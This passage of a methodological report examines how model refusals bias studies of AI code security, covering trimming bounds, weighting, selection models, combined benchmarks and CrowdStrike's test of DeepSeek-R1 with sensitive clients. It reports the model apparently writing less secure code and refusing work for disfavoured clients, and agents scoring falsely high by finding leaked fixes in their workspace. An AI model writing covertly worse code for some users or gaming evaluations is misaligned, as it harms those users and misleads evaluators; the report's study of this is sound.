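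Grouping programs by task can also narrow Lee's bounds. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains that trimming within groups that share the same background characteristics can never widen them. In the login and utility example, where the sensitive client lost mostly utilities, trimming all the neutral programs together puts the effect between −10.0 and +26.4 points, while trimming login pages and utilities separately puts it between −10.0 and +8.2. The upper bound falls because separate trimming can remove only 50 of the 500 neutral login pages, so at least 100 vulnerable ones remain.

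### Tasks that yield no code

A researcher can compare a task between contexts only if the model wrote code for it in both. If the model refuses a task 90% of the time, five repeats yield no code with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. With twenty repeats, the probability is still 12%. A 95% chance of at least one program requires 29 repeats, and if they yield only one, the task's measured vulnerability rate can only be 0% or 100%.

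Suppose a study has 50 tasks of this kind among its 100. After five repeats, about 30 of them will have no sensitive code. Leaving those 30 out of the sensitive average but keeping them in the neutral one would bring back the imbalance that standardising was meant to remove. Leaving them out of both averages keeps the comparison fair but excludes many of the tasks where the client's name most affected refusals. A cautious researcher can instead keep them and allow their missing rates to be anything from 0% to 100%. With 100 equally weighted tasks, each task without sensitive code widens the interval by one percentage point.

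In the industry benchmark by Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, standardising can't estimate how the framing changed DeepSeek R1's flag rate on the three tasks that produced flags, because the model wrote no code for any of them when the prompt was neutral.

Resending each prompt until the model returns code fills in the missing samples and keeps the mix of tasks constant, but the sample then includes only the attempts in which the model produced code. If the researcher caps the number of retries, some tasks will still have no code.

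*Please call again* (Behaghel, Crépon and colleagues, 2014) corrects for people who don't answer surveys by using the number of calls each respondent needed before answering, which gives tighter bounds than comparable methods. A code study that retries refusals could similarly record whether each program came from the first attempt or a later one.

In the login and utility example, 26.4% of the sensitive programs from the first attempt are vulnerable. Retrying the 450 refused requests once would yield about 45 login pages and 80 utilities, of which 17.2% would be vulnerable. The drop shows that the model had refused mostly safe tasks. But for the reluctant draws, both attempts give 23.3%. Retrying a model differs from calling a survey respondent again, because each attempt is a fresh draw, while the person who answers the fourth call is the same one who missed the first three. A steady rate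 across attempts is therefore not evidence that the refused draws were like the answered ones.

### Weighting the programs that exist

Inverse-probability weighting corrects the mix of tasks in another way. It counts each scored program as 1/c programs, where c is the completion rate of its task in that context, so that programs from often-refused tasks also represent the refused requests. In the sensitive context of the login and utility example:

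| | Login pages | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 90% | 20% |
| Weight of each program | 1.11 | 5 |
| Scored programs, before and after weighting | 450 → 500 | 100 → 500 |
| Vulnerable programs, before and after weighting | 135 → 150 | 10 → 50 |

The weighted rate is 200 of 1,000, or 20%, the same as the standardised rate. The two methods agree exactly whenever the weights come from each task's own completion rate and each task counts in proportion to its number of requests. In the example of reluctant draws, every program gets the same weight of 1.67 (1 divided by 0.6), so the rate stays at 23.3%.

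*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) addresses a closely related problem, which is how to estimate the score that a program that sorts data into categories would have received if it had never declined to answer. It treats the unanswered cases as missing data and relies on two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded features, declining must be unrelated to the score, and every kind of case must have some chance of an answer. The reluctant draws violate the first assumption, and tasks that the model always refuses violate the second.

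Weighting is more useful when a study has thousands of tasks and sends each only once or twice. The researcher can then predict completion from features such as the programming language, the length of the prompt and whether the task involves passwords, though the prediction may be poor. The weights also show how little evidence some results rest on. In the table above, each utility program represents five requests, so misjudging one utility affects the result as much as misjudging four or five login pages.

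### Models of the refusal itself

Heckman's selection model, a method from economics, allows refused draws to differ from answered ones even within a task. Lee describes it and explains why he did not use it. Adapted to code, it links two equations, one predicting how likely the language model is to answer a request and the other how likely its code is to contain a flaw. Each equation has an error term for unrecorded influences. If the influences that make an answer less likely also make the code worse, the error terms are correlated, and the method estimates this correlation and corrects for it.

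A credible correction usually requires an exclusion restriction, a variable that changes whether the model refuses but does not directly affect the security of its code. For example, the variable could be the choice between two harmless phrasings of the sensitive prompt that lead to different refusal rates.

| Sensitive context | Phrasing A | Phrasing B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
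| Scored programs | 550 | 750 |
| Vulnerable programs | 143 | 223 |

If phrasing B gets code for every request that phrasing A does, and neither phrasing affects the code itself, then the 200 extra programs include 80 vulnerable ones, a rate of 40%. The model was evidently refusing requests on which its code would have been worse. If the 250 requests that still lack code resemble those 200, the sensitive rate over all requests is 32.3%, well above the 26.0% among programs from phrasing A. That resemblance is a guess, since neither phrasing produced code for the 250 requests. A full selection model replaces the guess with an assumption about the statistical distribution of the errors, which can be just as hard to defend.

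A variable that meets the condition is hard to find. Lee found none for Job Corps, because everything that predicted employment, such as education, race and criminal history, could also affect wages. The settings of a language model raise the same problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, refused at least 471 of 480 requests about veterinary dilemmas under each of two settings, but none of 480 when it had a budget for reasoning before answering. That is close to the largest change possible, but extra reasoning probably also changes the quality of code, so a shift in the vulnerability rate would not show which requests the model had been refusing.

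A researcher can test part of the condition in the neutral context. If the model answers nearly everything there under both phrasings, and the vulnerability rates match, the phrasing probably has no direct effect on neutral code, though it could still affect sensitive code. A separate filter whose strictness varied at random would be a better candidate because it doesn't change the code, but it would reveal only what the filter had blocked, not what the model itself declined to write.

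### How different the refused code would have to be

Worst-case bounds assume that either all or none of the refused programs would have been vulnerable, and few people would believe either. Standardising and weighting assume that refused programs would have been as secure as the answered ones for the same task, which is convenient but often unfounded. Sensitivity analysis is a compromise between the two that calculates how much the refused code's security would have to differ from the answered code's to change the conclusion.

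In the first invented example, suppose again that 20% of the 50 missing neutral programs would have been vulnerable, which puts the neutral rate at 20.0%. The comparison then depends on how many of the 450 missing sensitive programs would have been vulnerable.

| Share of the missing sensitive programs that would have been vulnerable | Sensitive rate over all requests | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.3% | −5.7 points |
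| 10% | 18.8% | −1.2 points |
| 12.7% | 20.0% | None |
| 26% | 26.0% | +6.0 points |
| 40% | 32.3% | +12.3 points |
| 100% | 59.3% | +39.3 points |

The claim that naming the sensitive client makes code worse holds unless the refused code would have been vulnerable less than half as often as the code the model wrote. The vulnerability rate below which the claim fails ranges from 10.4%, if all 50 unwritten neutral programs would have been secure, to 21.6%, if all of them would have been vulnerable. A reader who believes that at least 22% of the refused code would have been vulnerable can therefore accept the claim under any assumption about the neutral programs.

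A result in the other direction also has a tipping point. When the model mostly refused login pages, the sensitive client's code appeared safer, with 13.6% of programs vulnerable against 20%. That advantage disappears if 27.8% of the refused programs would have been vulnerable, about twice the rate among those scored. Such a rate is plausible, because the refused requests were for 400 login pages and 50 utilities, and exactly 27.8% of the model's neutral code for that mix is vulnerable.

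The neutral code is therefore the natural starting point for judging what is plausible. Once the researcher has compared the contexts task by task, what remains unknown is how the refused draws of a task differ from the answered ones. Let λ be the vulnerability rate that the refused draws would have had, divided by the rate among the scored programs for the same task. If the model had answered everything, the rate for that task would be

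v × [c + λ × (1 − c)]

Setting λ = 1 gives the standardised result. In the example of reluctant draws, c is 0.6, v is 23.3%, and 40% of the refused draws would have been vulnerable. λ is therefore about 1.7, and the formula gives the true rate of 30%. The researcher would not know λ, but could report that the effect is 3.3 points at λ = 1, 12.7 points at λ = 2, and zero at λ = 0.64.

Altering a model so that it no longer refuses would not reveal λ, because the result would be a different model. Kashif and colleagues note that a similar remedy in bias testing is an intervention on the model.

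Comparing tasks can give a hint about λ. If reluctance causes both refusals and insecure code, the tasks that the model refuses more often for the sensitive client should also show a larger rise in vulnerability among the programs it does write. With the chances of refusal and of a flaw used in the example of reluctant draws, a task with 20% reluctant draws would have a refusal rate of 16% and a measured rise of about one point, while a task with 80% reluctant draws would have a refusal rate of 64% and a rise of about nine points. This pattern would make values of λ above 1 more believable, though it could also arise if the client's name had a stronger effect on some tasks than on others.

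The range of λ is still a judgement, and a researcher who chooses it after seeing the results can make almost any conclusion look robust or fragile. Choosing the range beforehand avoids this, and publishing the tipping point with the counts lets readers who disagree about the refused code apply their own range.

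## Measuring refusal and code quality as joint outcomes

Any estimate of how secure the refused code would have been depends on an assumption. A researcher can avoid that assumption by testing whether naming the client changed what the model returned. This test uses every request, including those the model refused.

### Four outcomes for every request

A joint outcome records both whether a request returned code and how good that code was. A simple version has four categories: no code, unusable code, vulnerable code, and working code with no detected flaw. In the first invented example, 50 neutral and 450 sensitive requests ended without scored code. Suppose that 10 of those neutral requests and 30 of those sensitive requests returned code too broken to score, and that all the scored programs worked.

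| Outcome | Neutral context | Sensitive context | Contribution to chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 40 | 420 | 313.9 |
| Unusable code | 10 | 30 | 10.0 |
| Vulnerable code | 190 | 143 | 6.6 |
| Working code, no flaw found | 760 | 407 | 106.8 |
| All requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 437.3 |

A chi-squared test checks whether both contexts could have the same distribution of outcomes. If Y is the outcome and A the context, the hypothesis is P(Y = y | A = 0) = P(Y = y | A = 1) for every outcome y. When both contexts have the same number of requests, each row contributes the squared difference between its two counts, divided by their sum. The total of 437 is far above 7.8, the conventional threshold for four outcomes.

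This test has no selection problem, because no request is dropped from either column.

However, the test does not show which part of the model's behaviour changed. Almost three-quarters of the total comes from the requests that produced no code. The test would also correctly reject equal distributions in the login and utility example, where the client's name affected only refusals. The vulnerable row alone does not identify the change either, because it depends on both the amount of code and its quality.

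Pooling the tasks can also hide changes. If naming the client made login pages worse and utilities better by the same number of programs, the totals would not change. A permutation test avoids this by comparing the contexts within each task. The researcher adds up the chi-squared values for each task, then shuffles the context labels among the requests for each task and recalculates the sum. Repeating the shuffle thousands of times shows how often chance alone produces a sum as large as the real one. Because labels never move between tasks, the test also accounts for the similarity between repeats of the same task.

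Models also react to harmless changes of wording, so a large enough study will find a statistically significant difference between the distributions of answers to almost any two prompts. The size of the difference therefore matters more than the p-value. One measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of answers in each category. Here it is 40%, which means that at least 40% of the answers to the neutral prompt would have to change category to match the distribution for the sensitive one. Researchers can compare this figure with the distance between two harmless contexts that received the same number of requests.

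### One equation for completion and one for vulnerability

A two-part model, also called a hurdle model, separates the two changes that the joint test combines. *Skewed Pivot-Blend Modeling with Applications to Semicontinuous Outcomes* (2024) traces it to Cragg (1971) and Mullahy (1998), while Maruotti et al. (2020), in *A two-part finite mixture quantile regression model for semi-continuous longitudinal data*, credit Duan and colleagues. Statisticians use it for data with many zeros, such as daily rainfall, where one equation predicts whether it rains and another how much. The version for code is

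completion: logit P(S = 1) = α₀ + α₁A + a(t)

vulnerability: logit P(V = 1 | S = 1) = β₀ + β₁A + b(t)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, and S and V record scored code and vulnerability as before. The task effect a(t) is high for tasks that the model completes readily, and b(t) is high for tasks on which its code is often vulnerable. The coefficients α₁ and β₁ measure the effect of context on completion and on vulnerability among scored code, respectively. In the first invented example, ignoring task effects, the odds of completion in the sensitive context are 0.06 times those in the neutral context, and the odds of vulnerability among scored code are 1.4 times those in the neutral context.

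The statistical model also estimates the correlation between a(t) and b(t). A negative correlation means that the language model tends to refuse the tasks on which its code is riskier, while a positive one means that it tends to refuse the safer tasks, as when it declined mostly utilities. The sign shows which way refusals have skewed the mix of tasks behind the finished programs.

A single correlation is too crude if the client's name changes which tasks the model refuses. In the login and utility example, the model completed every task in the neutral context, so any pattern existed only in the sensitive one. A fuller statistical model lets the effect of context vary by task in both equations. It can then estimate whether the tasks with the largest rise in refusals also have the largest rise in vulnerability, which would suggest a shared reluctance. But this model needs four effects per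 task, with ten variances and correlations among them. According to *Is it even rainier in North Vancouver?* (2017), even a simple two-part model with correlated effects needs a substantial number of parameters. The nine tasks of Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran would be far too few to estimate the fuller model.

The vulnerability equation still describes only scored code, because V has a value only for programs that exist. The correlation between task effects is measured across tasks, so it does not show how refused draws differ from answered draws of the same task. In the example of reluctant draws, the equation would put the odds of vulnerability in the sensitive context at 1.2 times the neutral odds, but the ratio would have been 1.7 if every draw had produced code. Heckman's selection model supports inferences about unwritten code only because it uses a different correlation, between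 the errors for individual requests.

Rainfall doesn't have this difficulty because a dry day has a true total of zero. Multiplying the chance of rain by the average rainfall on wet days therefore gives the average over all days. Statisticians call this the overall marginal mean, and *Two-part models with stochastic processes for modelling longitudinal semicontinuous data* (2017) models it for patients with psoriatic arthritis. For code, multiplying the two parts gives vulnerable code per request.

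### What a refusal costs

Some users need a single figure, for instance to decide whether a model is good enough for a particular client. The figure has to include a judgement about refusals, which can at least be explicit. Let a vulnerable answer cost 1, a request without scored code cost r, and a secure program cost nothing. The average cost of a request is then

r × (share without scored code) + (share with vulnerable code)

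| Cost of a refusal, r | Neutral cost per 100 requests | Sensitive cost per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.0 | 14.3 |
| 0.05 | 19.3 | 16.6 |
| 0.12 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| 0.25 | 20.3 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 59.3 |

The sensitive context is worse whenever r exceeds about 0.12. This threshold is the fall in vulnerable code per request (4.7 points) divided by the rise in requests without scored code (40 points). With 1,000 independent requests per context, sampling error alone would make the threshold uncertain, with a range of about 0.04 to 0.20.

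At a threshold of 0.12, one vulnerable program is as bad as eight or nine refusals. Suppose a developer loses an hour of work for each missing program. If the average loss from a vulnerable program is four hours, including the rare serious attack, r is 0.25 and the sensitive client is worse off. If the average loss is 100 hours, as it might be in a payment system, r is 0.01 and the sensitive client is better off because the refusals prevented some of these larger losses.

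Publishing the threshold lets readers apply their own penalties. They may also want to penalize unusable code more than a plain refusal, because a developer can lose time before discovering that a program doesn't work. The calculation is of little use to an auditor, who can't tell from any value of r whether the model wrote worse code for the client.

### Risk–coverage curves

Research on selective prediction deals with a similar trade-off in classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories and may decline to answer when unsure. Coverage is the share of cases that a classifier answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines the risk–coverage curve as selective risk plotted against coverage. Later work, including *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), credits the curve to El-Yaniv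 and Wiener (2010). To draw the curve, a researcher ranks the cases by the classifier's confidence and calculates the error rate as the classifier answers more of them.

In a code study, coverage corresponds to the completion rate and selective risk to the vulnerability rate among scored code. In the invented example, the neutral context has 95% coverage and 20% risk, and the sensitive context has 55% coverage and 26% risk. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) explains that a classifier can reduce its risk by rejecting more cases, which lowers its coverage. In the sensitive context, the code model had lower coverage but higher risk. This is clear on a plot of risk against coverage, but easy to miss if the sensitive context's result is reported only as 14.3% vulnerable code per request.

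But each context provides only one point on its curve, and a fair comparison would hold coverage constant. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which applies these curves to scientific questions, reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. Lowering the neutral coverage to 55% would mean discarding 400 neutral programs without knowing which ones to discard, so the remaining risk could be anything from 0% to 34.5%, as with trimming.

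The sensitive curve can't extend beyond 55% coverage either. A classifier's test cases have known correct answers, so a researcher can lower the confidence threshold and count the errors on cases that the classifier would have declined. A refused program was never written, so a researcher can't check it for errors. Without the rest of the curve, researchers also can't calculate the usual summary, the area under the curve, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets as the average risk over evenly spaced levels of coverage from 0% to 100%.

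### Benchmarks that test function and security together

Several code benchmarks already count an answer as a success only if it both works and is secure, because programs that do nothing are hard to attack. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* reports that 37% to 60% of the outputs it tested from security-improving methods counted as secure but did not work. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that such methods often made working code secure but broken, mainly by removing the vulnerable part or producing irrelevant output.

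Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, introduced CodeGuard+, a set of 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python with tests for each. Their main metric, secure-pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k answers passes both the functional tests and the security check. If a model gives n answers to a task and s of them pass both, the estimate for that task is

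1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. For k = 1 the formula reduces to s / n, the share of all answers that are working and secure.

A model with special security training scored 71.9% on an older measure, which gave the percentage of secure programs after removing duplicates and programs that did not compile. Fu and colleagues measured a secure-pass@1 of only 29.1% for the same model. Its advantage over the model without that training shrank from 18.3 points on the older measure to 3.1 on secure-pass@1. In one case, the trained model had completed a program with only comments.

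They also define secure@k_pass, which looks only at answers that pass the functional tests and so resembles the vulnerability rate among scored code. If no answer to a task passes, the task scores 0. This convention could create a false difference between contexts. Suppose 80% of a model's working programs are secure on each of ten tasks, whoever the client is, but the model always refuses two of the tasks for one client. That client's average for k = 1 would fall from 80% to 64%, even though the working code is just as secure.

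*CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 119 tasks in five languages, most of them short functions. Its func@k is the probability that at least one of k answers works, and its func-sec@k is the probability that at least one both works and is secure. Peng and colleagues wrote detailed task descriptions partly to avoid confusing a model's failure to understand a task with a refusal to do it. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for 32 models on the same tasks, with 100 answers per task from each model. Among the newest flagship models, the share of answers that worked but were vulnerable ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

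BaxBench, Vero and colleagues' benchmark of web backends, runs attacks on the programs that pass its functional tests. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the attacks succeed against about half of these programs.

SusVibes tests coding agents, which are systems that edit files and run programs on their own over many steps. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built its 186 tasks from features in real projects that human programmers had once implemented with a vulnerability (*Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, 2025). The agent submits one solution per task. FuncPass is the share of tasks where that solution passes the functional tests, and SecPass is the share where it also passes the security tests. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in the SWE-agent framework, scored 57.0% on FuncPass and 11.8% on SecPass, so 79% of its working solutions were vulnerable.

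Newer agents have improved more in function than in security. In spring 2026, Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 had a FuncPass of 84.4% and a SecPass of 7.8% on the *Agent Security League*, a leaderboard that the security company Endor Labs runs on an extended version of SusVibes. By August the best SecPass was 29.0%, for Cursor with Claude Fable 5, according to Uvik's *AI coding agent security benchmark*. Compagna (2026), in *Recall not reasoning*, reports for Endor Labs that several early leaderboard results for new models were too high, partly because agents had recalled published fixes or found leaked ones in their workspace. The large gap between function and security remained after re-evaluation.

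### What one combined score hides

Published results show that a single score reveals little about which part of a model's behaviour changed. The table compares three pairs of results, all for one attempt per task. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model or prompt | Working | Working and secure | Working but vulnerable | Vulnerable share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
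| CodeLlama 7B | 30.8% | 13.8% | 17.0% | 55% |
| The same with SafeCoder security training | 15.4% | 7.4% | 8.0% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69.0% | 38.1% | 30.9% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% | 28% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet on SusVibes, general security reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% | 79% |
| The same, asked to identify likely weaknesses first | 50.0% | 14.5% | 35.5% | 71% |

The first four rows come from CWEval. Santos de Moura and colleagues use the column of working but vulnerable code as their main measure and call it the functionality–security gap. With one attempt per request, the gap is a version of vulnerable code per request, so it shrinks when a model writes fewer working programs. SafeCoder halved the gap mainly by halving the number of working programs, while the share of them that were vulnerable barely changed. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training taught the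 model to avoid security-sensitive code altogether. Between the two Gemini models, the gap hardly changed, but the vulnerable share of working code fell by a third. Researchers who compare clients by this gap could therefore mistake refusals for better security.

The combined score falls with every refusal and every broken program, so a lower score for one client could come from more refusals, more bugs or more vulnerabilities. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the strict requirement as its main outcome but notes that it hides partial functional progress, so it also reports a score that weights security by the share of functional tests passed. A graded score like this is fairer to nearly complete programs but still mixes function with security.

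Allowing many attempts can hide refusals almost completely. In the first invented example, 76.0% of neutral requests and 40.7% of sensitive ones yield a program without a known flaw. If all tasks were alike, the chance of at least one such program in ten attempts would be nearly 100% in the neutral context and 99.5% in the sensitive one, so the gap would shrink from 35 points to half a point.

Zhao and colleagues separate the two abilities by comparing models only on tasks that all of them solved, which resembles restricting the comparison to always-answered requests. This reverses the ranking of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In SWE-agent, Claude has a higher SecPass, 11.8% against 6.5%, because it solves about three times as many tasks. But on the tasks that every model solved, averaged over three agent frameworks, Claude's solutions were secure 18.3% of the time and Gemini's 30.4%.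 This evidence is weak because the comparison uses few tasks. Gemini solved between 24 and 37 tasks in each framework, so the models can't have had more than that in common, and a difference of 12 points amounts to about four tasks at most.

They also tabulate how the outcome for each task changed when they asked the agent to identify likely weaknesses before writing code. Insecure solutions often became secure, but some secure ones stopped working, which explains why SecPass rose by less than three points. A comparison of clients could use the same kind of table, with refusal as an additional outcome. It would need a baseline, because outcomes also vary between runs of the same prompt. If every task had the neutral probabilities in the first invented example, about 38% of the outcomes would differ between two such runs.

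### A protocol for new studies

Researchers can prevent much of the bias from missing code before a study begins. They should write down how they will classify every kind of answer, including awkward ones such as a refusal that contains an example, and not change the rules after seeing results by context. They should also record function and security separately for each program. Readers can then see whether the results change when a program that fails its tests and exposes a password is counted as unusable instead of vulnerable.

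Whoever applies the rules should not know the context. The client's name often appears in the code, for example in a page title or a comment, so hiding the system prompt is not enough. A script can replace each name with the same placeholder before a person or a judging model sees the answer. Names in refusals need to be replaced too, since many refusals mention the client.

Researchers should set generous token limits and log the stop reason for every request, so that they don't mistake an answer cut off by the limit for a refusal. CWEval originally allowed 2,048 tokens, the limit that probably kept DeepSeek R1 from answering in the industry benchmark. Santos de Moura and colleagues considered this too short for reasoning models and raised it to 65,536 for most of the models they ran. Retry rules must be the same in every context. The main result should come from the first attempt, because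 retries shrink the difference in refusals and can change which code gets scored.

Before deciding how many requests to send, researchers can run a pilot to measure how often the model refuses. The pilot should cover every task in every context, since an average completion rate of 55% could mean that the model answers every task about half the time or that it never answers nearly half of them. More requests would help in the first case but not in the second. If the pilot leads to new rules, researchers should exclude its answers from the main analysis.

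Harmless controls such as Booz Allen's football fan club show how much results vary for incidental reasons, but models rarely refuse to work for one. A study of politically sensitive clients also needs controls that models sometimes refuse for an unrelated reason, such as a legal casino or a gun shop. If the vulnerability rate among scored code rises for these clients too, politics is a less likely explanation than refusal or general caution. The most informative control is refused about as often as the sensitive client, and on similar tasks. The pilot can help identify such a control.

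The final report should give the number of requests and all four outcomes for each task in each context, because an average completion rate would hide a task that one client never received code for. It should also give bounds for the missing code alongside the main estimate.

### How many requests a study needs

Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the vulnerability rate among scored code from 20% to 26%, using the conventional 5% significance level. For independent answers, the number of scored answers in each context is

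n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.74) / 0.06² ≈ 770

At a completion rate of 55%, the sensitive context needs about 1,400 requests to produce 770 scored answers. The neutral context, at 95%, needs about 810. Sending equal numbers takes only slightly more requests in total, about 1,130 per context, because the extra neutral programs partly make up for the missing sensitive ones. Detecting the difference in completion rates takes only a few dozen requests per context.

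These totals depend on the completion rate estimated from the pilot. If 55 of 100 pilot requests produce scored code, the true completion rate could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the sensitive context could need between 1,200 and 1,700 requests.

For conclusions about coding tasks in general, repeating a task adds less information than adding a new one. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore treat their data as 119 clusters, one per task, rather than as thousands of independent answers. Using the same tasks in both contexts cancels out differences in how risky the tasks are, but the effect of the client's name may still vary from task to task.

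Suppose the effect averages six points and has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks. A study with 77 tasks and ten scored answers per task in each context would have the required 770 answers, but only about a 59% chance of detecting the effect. Reaching 80% would take about 126 tasks with ten scored answers each, or 1,260 in all, which means about 2,300 sensitive requests. With the original 77 tasks, it would take more than 2,100 scored answers per context. With 49 tasks or fewer, no number of repeats would give an 80% chance. This limit doesn't apply to researchers who only want to know how the model behaves on their own list of tasks, and for them more repeats are as useful as more tasks.

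## What the published studies of client identity can support

Three companies have tested whether naming a client changes the security of a model's code. CrowdStrike used 50 coding tasks, Booz Allen used eight, and Hirundo, a company that modifies language models, used one. Results from so few tasks reveal little about coding in general, but they can show how naming different clients affects a model's code on those tasks. The companies mostly published percentages rather than counts. Figures labelled "recalculated" below were calculated from those percentages for this report.

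### CrowdStrike's 121 descriptions of the client

CrowdStrike divided its 50 tasks among ten security categories, such as cryptography and database access, and paired each task with 121 descriptions of the client. Most descriptions combined a general context ("for a financial institution") with a place or group ("based in Taiwan"), and some named a single organisation. CrowdStrike sent each pairing five times, making 250 requests per description. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt named no client and 27.2% of the time for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

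The post reports no significance test for this difference. If both figures rest on 250 independent requests, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.03. That would be significant for a single comparison planned in advance, but there were 120 descriptions to compare with the baseline. Even if none of them had any effect, three or four would typically reach p = 0.03 by chance. The usual correction for 120 comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.0004. CrowdStrike calls several of its differences statistically significant without saying which test it used or whether it made such a correction. The simple test also ignores that tasks were matched between contexts, and a task-by-task comparison could make the evidence stronger or weaker.

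The Tibet example adds both Tibet and a control system to the baseline prompt. An earlier *Washington Post* report, from September 2025, helps to separate their effects. Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes the report's figures, which appear to come from the same experiment.

| Client in the prompt | Published flaw rate | Recalculated count out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
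| None | 19% | 47 or 48 |
| Industrial control system | 22.8% | 57 |
| Industrial control system based in Tibet | 27.2% | 68 |
| Industrial control system run by the Islamic State | 42.1% | No whole number fits |

Mentioning a control system raised the rate by 3.8 percentage points, and also mentioning Tibet raised it by another 4.4. The recalculated p-value for the second increase is about 0.26. If the figures come from one experiment, they provide hardly any evidence that mentioning Tibet made the code worse.

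Refusals probably had little to do with the Tibet figure. According to the *Post*, DeepSeek refused outright only when the client was the Islamic State or Falun Gong. The percentages are consistent with this, since 22.8% and 27.2% are exactly 57 and 68 of 250, as expected if every request was counted. This is only weak support, because any percentage with one decimal place has a one-in-four chance of matching a whole number out of 250. A few empty or cut-off answers could also have been left out of the count, since 67 of 246 also rounds to 27.2%.

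### The clients that DeepSeek-R1 refused

Refusals matter much more for the Islamic State. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, so at most 39% could have produced code. If it refused requests for control systems about as often as other requests for the group, fewer than 42.1% of those requests can have produced vulnerable code, so CrowdStrike must have either left refusals out of the denominator or counted some of them as vulnerable. The first is far more likely, although CrowdStrike's post does not explain how the rates account for refusals.

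On that reading, the same figures give three different comparisons.

| Recalculated for industrial control systems | No group named | Islamic State |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability rate among scored code | 22.8% | 42.1% |
| Vulnerable code per request | 22.8% | 16.4% |
| Code not found vulnerable per request | 77.2% | 22.6% |

As in the first invented example, the first two rows point in opposite directions. The difference among scored programs has a recalculated p-value of about 0.0003 and remains significant after correction for 120 comparisons. This is the study's strongest statistical result, and also the one refusals could distort most. If the neutral programs are trimmed, as Lee did with wages, the effect among always-answered requests could be anywhere from −16 to +42 points.

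A less extreme assumption favours CrowdStrike's interpretation. If DeepSeek-R1 had answered every request, its code for the Islamic State would still have been worse if at least about 10% of the refused programs had been vulnerable. That threshold is less than half the rate for control systems with no group named. It would be surprising if the model had refused only requests for which it would have written unusually secure code.

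CrowdStrike's post reports that mentioning Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but it gives no vulnerability rate. With 45% of requests refused, the trimming bounds would exclude zero only if more than 41% of the scored control-system programs were vulnerable. The *Washington Post* described code for Falun Gong as only somewhat more likely to be poor, so the bounds probably include zero. Readers therefore cannot tell whether always-answered requests received worse code when the client was Falun Gong, the subject of CrowdStrike's best-known refusals.

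### Which results the post left out

Uren (2025) wrote in the Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that CrowdStrike might be cherry-picking its worst results. He pointed out that the 27% figure applied only to control systems in Tibet, and that the post gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other contexts. He assumed those rates were less striking.

The design makes this criticism more serious. The published list has 12 general contexts and nine places or groups, with a blank option in each, plus 13 named organisations. Pairing every general context with every place or group and using each organisation alone gives exactly 121 descriptions. Tibet would then appear in 12 descriptions, covering 3,000 requests. Comparing the average for those requests with the average for the 3,000 that named no place could reliably detect a difference of about three points.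 Publishing the result for only one of the 12 descriptions loses most of that precision.

It also makes a chance result more likely. If all 12 Tibet descriptions had the same true vulnerability rate, the highest of the 12 measured rates would typically be about four points above their average. That is roughly the difference between the rates for control systems in Tibet and control systems in general. CrowdStrike could answer the criticism by publishing a two-page table of the 121 rates with their completion rates.

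The judging model is another source of uncertainty. It was 91% accurate on 85 answers, which implies eight mistakes. Its F1 score, which balances missed flaws against false alarms, was 0.89. Together, these figures imply that the human annotator considered between 36% and 49% of those answers vulnerable. That is about twice DeepSeek-R1's baseline rate, so the checked answers probably came largely from weaker models or riskier prompts.

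A check of 85 answers also cannot show whether the judge treated all clients alike, because it covers fewer than one answer per description on average. CrowdStrike does not say whether the judge could see the client's name. If the name raised the judge's false-alarm rate by ten percentage points, that alone would add about eight points to the measured vulnerability rate, as much as the published gap between Tibet and the baseline.

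The post also describes a follow-up test whose results do not depend on small differences in rates. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community organisation, using a prompt with several sensitive terms. The model wrote a working application with a sign-up form and an administration page, but the application never checked whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administration page and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. 35% of the versions stored passwords with weak hashing or none. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but far less severe ones.

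CrowdStrike's post does not say how many websites the researchers requested for either client, or whether the model refused any of the requests. If the gap is as large as CrowdStrike describes, harmless changes of wording probably don't explain it. But a missing login can result from simplification as well as carelessness, and nobody has published a count of the security-relevant steps in the two sets of websites.

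### Booz Allen's vulnerability scores

Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and the American model Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Four of its tasks asked for a new application, three asked for changes to existing code, and one asked the model to find ten planted flaws in a program. The system prompt used one of 27 wordings, including one that named no client. The company ran the tests in English and Mandarin but has so far published only the English findings.

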